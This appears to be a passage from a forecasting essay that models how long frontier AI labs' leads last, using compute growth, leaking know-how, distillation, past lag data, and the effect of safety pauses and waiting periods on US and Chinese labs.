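The growth rate may also be out of date. METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as before. If effective compute has sped up in the same way, it now grows 225-fold a year (15 × 15). A tenfold gap would then amount to a lead of only five months, and lags of three to eight months would imply gaps of about four to 37 times. This would remove the puzzle completely, but the evidence comes from one company, and nobody has shown that its effective compute grew that fast.

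Correcting errors in the measured lag would mostly make the puzzle smaller. Public tests probably overstate some followers' abilities, and leaders use models internally before releasing them, so the true lag is probably longer than the measured one. Adding two months to a measured lag makes the implied gap about 1.6 times as large.

### A lead made of secrets that leak

Suppose two labs have equal compute and the leader makes all the efficiency gains. Each gain starts as a secret and eventually reaches the follower. Let A be the logarithm of the leader's know-how advantage, h the rate at which new secrets add to it, and T the average time a secret lasts. Then:

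dA/dt = h − A/T

The leader's advantage, A, grows until secrets leak as fast as the leader finds new ones. It then settles at A = h × T, where h is the rate at which the leader finds secrets and T is the average time before a secret leaks. Lockheed's production experience behaved similarly, as building new planes replaced what workers forgot.

If efficiency triples every year, h is ln 3, or about 1.1 a year. If secrets last six months on average, A settles at 0.55, which makes the leader about 1.7 times as efficient as the follower. By the lag formula, this is a lead of 2.4 months. The lead lasts as long as the leader keeps finding new secrets at that rate, even though each one eventually leaks.

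The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Leader's efficiency advantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: secrets last six months | 1.7 times | 2.4 months |
| Secrets last three months | 1.3 times | 1.2 months |
| Secrets last a year | 3 times | 4.9 months |
| Half of all gains are public from the start | 1.3 times | 1.2 months |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 3.2 times | 3.5 months |
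| Compute grows only twofold a year | 1.7 times | 3.7 months |
| Compute stops growing | 1.7 times | 6 months |
| The follower finds different secrets of its own, half as fast | 1.3 times | 1.2 months |
| The follower finds its own secrets equally fast | None | None |

How long secrets last matters most to the forecast, and it is also what outsiders know least about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks while others might stay uniquely valuable for years. Suppose nine gains in ten leak after three months and the tenth lasts 33 months. The average is six months, which hides the fact that more than half of the leader's advantage comes from the long-lived tenth. A forecaster who sees most tricks spread quickly could easily underestimate the lead.

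Slower compute growth lengthens the lag even if the leader's advantage stays the same. The follower still needs the same 1.7-fold improvement, but takes longer to achieve it because its compute budget grows more slowly. If chip supply or financing became tight for everyone, leads measured in months would probably grow.

The last two rows show how compute can produce a lead in know-how. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold compute advantage makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because experiments don't all run in parallel. A follower with that disadvantage would find secrets about half as fast as the leader. The lead would disappear if the follower had the leader's budget and equally able researchers, so it is a standing lead, not a protected one.

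For a Chinese lab, a 3.5-fold gap in compute and a 1.7-fold gap in know-how multiply to a gap of about six times, or a lag of eight months. If distillation makes the follower four times as efficient, the gap falls to 1.5 times and the lag to just under two months. Nearly all recent estimates fall within that range, so the model is hard to test because it can easily be made to fit them.

It is more useful for showing how much a policy change could affect the lag. If the November chip rule doubled the compute gap to seven times and tighter safeguards halved the saving from distillation, the gap after distillation would rise from 1.5 times to six. The lag would grow from under two months to eight, close to the nine months Ahmed reports as a possible outcome.

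### The forecast that the gap would reach zero

A simpler method is to plot past lags and extend the line. Dborin (2026), a founder of the start-up Doubleword, did this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, dated June 22, 2026. Dborin measured how much earlier the best closed model had reached the best open-weight model's score. This gap had shrunk since about summer 2024, and a line of best fit reached zero around December 3, 2026.

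On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than the best open-weight model. The test isn't exact, because Raschka used the same firm's Progress Index instead, but switching between the two indexes would not eliminate a three-month gap.

Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously. The same post repeated the analysis for 18 benchmarks and found that the average gap had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The gap in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while the gap on most other tests had grown moderately. A forecast of no change from that average would have missed Raschka's figure by a little under two months, and a forecast based on Epoch AI's four-month average for early 2026 would have missed it by about one. Both would have been closer than the trend line, although the averages come from different sets of tests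 and the comparison covers a single day.

The trend line failed for reasons that would also apply to similar forecasts. Much of the progress behind it came from coding, and a gap that has already fallen from 15 months to one cannot shrink much further. A line also continues past zero, so extending this one into 2027 would have put open-weight models ahead of closed ones, with no explanation of how their makers had come to have more effective compute than Anthropic or OpenAI.

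A follower can't close its lag by copying alone, because it can't train on a leading model's answers until it can use that model, and it then needs at least a few weeks to train, test and release its own model. If copying explains why a lag has shrunk, the lag should level off above zero unless the follower finds enough improvements itself.

The lag on a given day depends on how recently a follower released a model, so a forecast of the average lag over several months is easier to get right, and to score fairly, than a forecast for one day.

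A sensible method is to start from the recent average lag and adjust it only when an input to the formula changes, such as the compute gap, the saving from distillation or the lifetime of secrets. After June 2026, the known changes were in chips and distillation, and they pointed towards a longer lag.

### Older arguments about leaders and followers

People argued about how long an AI lead would last well before anyone could measure one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a machine far more capable than people could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. He called this a decisive strategic advantage and thought a lead of months might be enough.

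For comparison, Bostrom looked at how long leads lasted in twentieth-century races over strategic technology. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States and took about five years to match American missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. The first American satellite followed Sputnik by less than four months, and the first American in space followed Yuri Gagarin by about three weeks. AI lags of a few months fall towards the short end of that range.

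Those lags don't measure how fast know-how spread, because in the closest races both countries had been working on the technology for years. The lags in the space race were short mostly because two large programmes ran side by side. Lags between American frontier labs may be short for the same reason, since the labs have similar budgets and work on similar ideas.

Bostrom's main point was that a lead matters only relative to the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts days, a leader three months ahead will finish before anyone else starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. *The polarity problem draft*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly compares how quickly the first power-seeking system gains power with how long the next one takes to appear.

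A lead measured in months can be misleading because the gap in effective compute can grow while the number of months stays constant. By the lag formula, a three-month lead at 15-fold growth a year is a twofold gap. If progress became four times as fast for both labs and the follower stayed three months behind, the gap would be 15-fold. Forecasters should therefore track the gap in effective compute as well as the lead in months.

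The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008 about how far ahead one AI project could get. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could race ahead of the rest of the world, even if it started in a small project. Hanson thought progress would come from many modest improvements spread over many organisations, which would copy and trade with one another, so no project would get far ahead.

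In the leakage model, Hanson's view corresponds to many small gains that leak quickly, which produce a small standing lead. Yudkowsky's corresponds to an occasional gain so large that the leader can use it to find the next ones before it leaks. At today's growth rates, a single secret that made a lab 100 times as efficient would be worth a 20-month lead.

Progress so far looks much more like Hanson's picture. The reasoning models that followed o1 were probably the biggest recent jump, and rivals had their own within months. But Yudkowsky was describing a stage when AI does most of the research, which labs are only now approaching. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic is the kind of change he expected, but he did not expect followers to speed up too, as they seem to have done.

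*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, treats secrets as something a rival can steal. In it, the leading American company restricts knowledge of its best model to a small group, but that group already includes Chinese spies. China then steals the model's weights. The theft narrows the American lead but doesn't end it, because China still has much less compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the scenario's companion, *Security Forecast*, as an example of an attempt to measure the impact of theft.

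The leakage model suggests that a one-time theft sets the leader back only temporarily. If a follower stole every secret on one day, the leader's 1.7-fold advantage would vanish, but new secrets would bring it back to 1.4-fold after six months, provided the thief was shut out. A spy who stays inside the lab does lasting damage, because each new secret leaks within weeks.

### How long a leader can afford to stop

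The length of a lead affects how long a lab or country can pause for safety without falling behind. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to the company's next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

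If Anthropic had stopped all research for six weeks, it would have lost 1.4 months of progress. That is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, depending on where in Amodei's range that lead falls.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) reports that in the group's model, the delay to the pretraining run sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this setback. The effect is small because researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models during the wait, then use what they learn in the delayed run.

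Both descriptions can be right. If customers get the next model six weeks late, Anthropic could lose much of its lead in released models while its ability to build dangerous systems hardly changes. Some readers doubted that Anthropic would lose much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't check that without the company's training schedule.

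Amodei also proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to speed up their own research, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. The estimates for this are larger.

| Waiting period | Estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Lifland: full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 days | Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14 days | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence | 37 days |
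| 60 days | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | Lifland: full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 days | Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figures aren't independent confirmation. They explain that the delay is only 126 days because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is slightly worse than the one being held back. The delay exceeds 60 days because slower research on earlier models also delays each later one.

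When a leading lab or country stops completely, followers take longer to catch up than its measured lead suggests, because they can no longer copy its progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. These figures imply that without American models and methods, China would progress at a third to two-thirds of the current American pace.

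A simple formula roughly estimates how long a leader can slow down before a follower catches up. Let L be the lead, measured in months of work at the leader's full pace. Let p be the follower's unaided pace and r the pace the leader chooses, both as fractions of that full pace. The follower catches up after L / (p − r) months. With a six-month lead and a follower at half the leader's full pace, the follower catches up in 12 months if the leader stops, in 24 months if the leader continues at a quarter of full pace, and never if the leader continues at half pace.

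Parrack's case for slowing down fits this rule. He thinks the United States could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute and spend the rest on safety, security and serving users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Lifland accepts that slowing down would help, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead allows, and so would probably need an agreement with China. Under the rule, the time gained by slowing down depends heavily on how much progress remains. For example, the AI Futures Project supposes that going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take 18 months at full speed. At half pace it would take 36 months, so the United States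 would gain a year and a half. That is a lot of time for testing and security work, but much less than Lifland wants.

The rule also assumes that the follower's pace is fixed. That pace would fall if the leader slowed down and left less to copy, and rise if the follower rented better agents or kept spying. No single lab can use the American lead over China to slow down on its own. If a lab is two months ahead of an American rival and stops alone, the rival catches up in about two months, because it already works at nearly full pace.

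Time spent on security can recover some of the lead lost to the delay. If a delay helped secrets last nine months instead of six, the baseline know-how lead would grow from 2.4 months to 3.7. That gain of 1.2 months is close to the lead lost in a complete six-week stop and much more than Lifland's two to three days. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead later, because its companies can't yet prevent a determined state from stealing their models.

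### Signs that a lead is becoming protected

A forecaster can measure part of the difference between a protected lead and a standing one by estimating the lag that compute explains, subtracting it from the measured lag and tracking what remains. If a follower has half the leader's compute and trails by seven months, compute explains about three. The other four come from differences in know-how, worse spending decisions by the follower or measurement errors.

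Those errors are large. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI's compute at 0.7 to 1.7 times Google DeepMind's. Under the formula, that range corresponds to anything from a disadvantage of almost two months to an advantage of more than two. A single comparison therefore can't reveal a know-how lead of 2.4 months. To show such a lead, the remainder has to stay positive, or grow, over several releases and against several followers.

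The table lists five things that outsiders or labs could track.

| Measure | Recent value | What would suggest protection |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of a follower with about as much compute as the leader | Meta was at least three months behind OpenAI in July 2026 | The lag stays the same or grows for a year or more while budgets match |
| Time from the first release using a new method to a rival's working version | About four months for reasoning models | Nine months or more for several methods in a row |
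| Lag on private tests compared with public ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro: about eight months in CAISI's tests, two in DeepSeek's own report | The private lag grows while the public one stays short |
| Lag of Chinese labs once distillation is harder | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days at release, probably trained mostly before the new safeguards | The lag grows by more than lost compute and lost training data can explain |
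| Research tasks that a lab's internal model completes compared with the model it sells | No lab has published this | A large difference that lasts beyond the usual wait before release |

The first row is the most direct evidence because it comes closest to the definition of a protected lead. The second is the easiest to track, but it needs a stable count of methods, since it is easy to find one technique that took a year to copy. A growing private lag is ambiguous because more tuning to public tests would also produce it.

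A longer lag is by itself a poor sign that the leader has gained protected know-how, because the lag would also lengthen if followers lost chips or compute growth slowed. A leader could also gain protected know-how while its lead in months shrank, because faster research shortens a lag without closing the gap.
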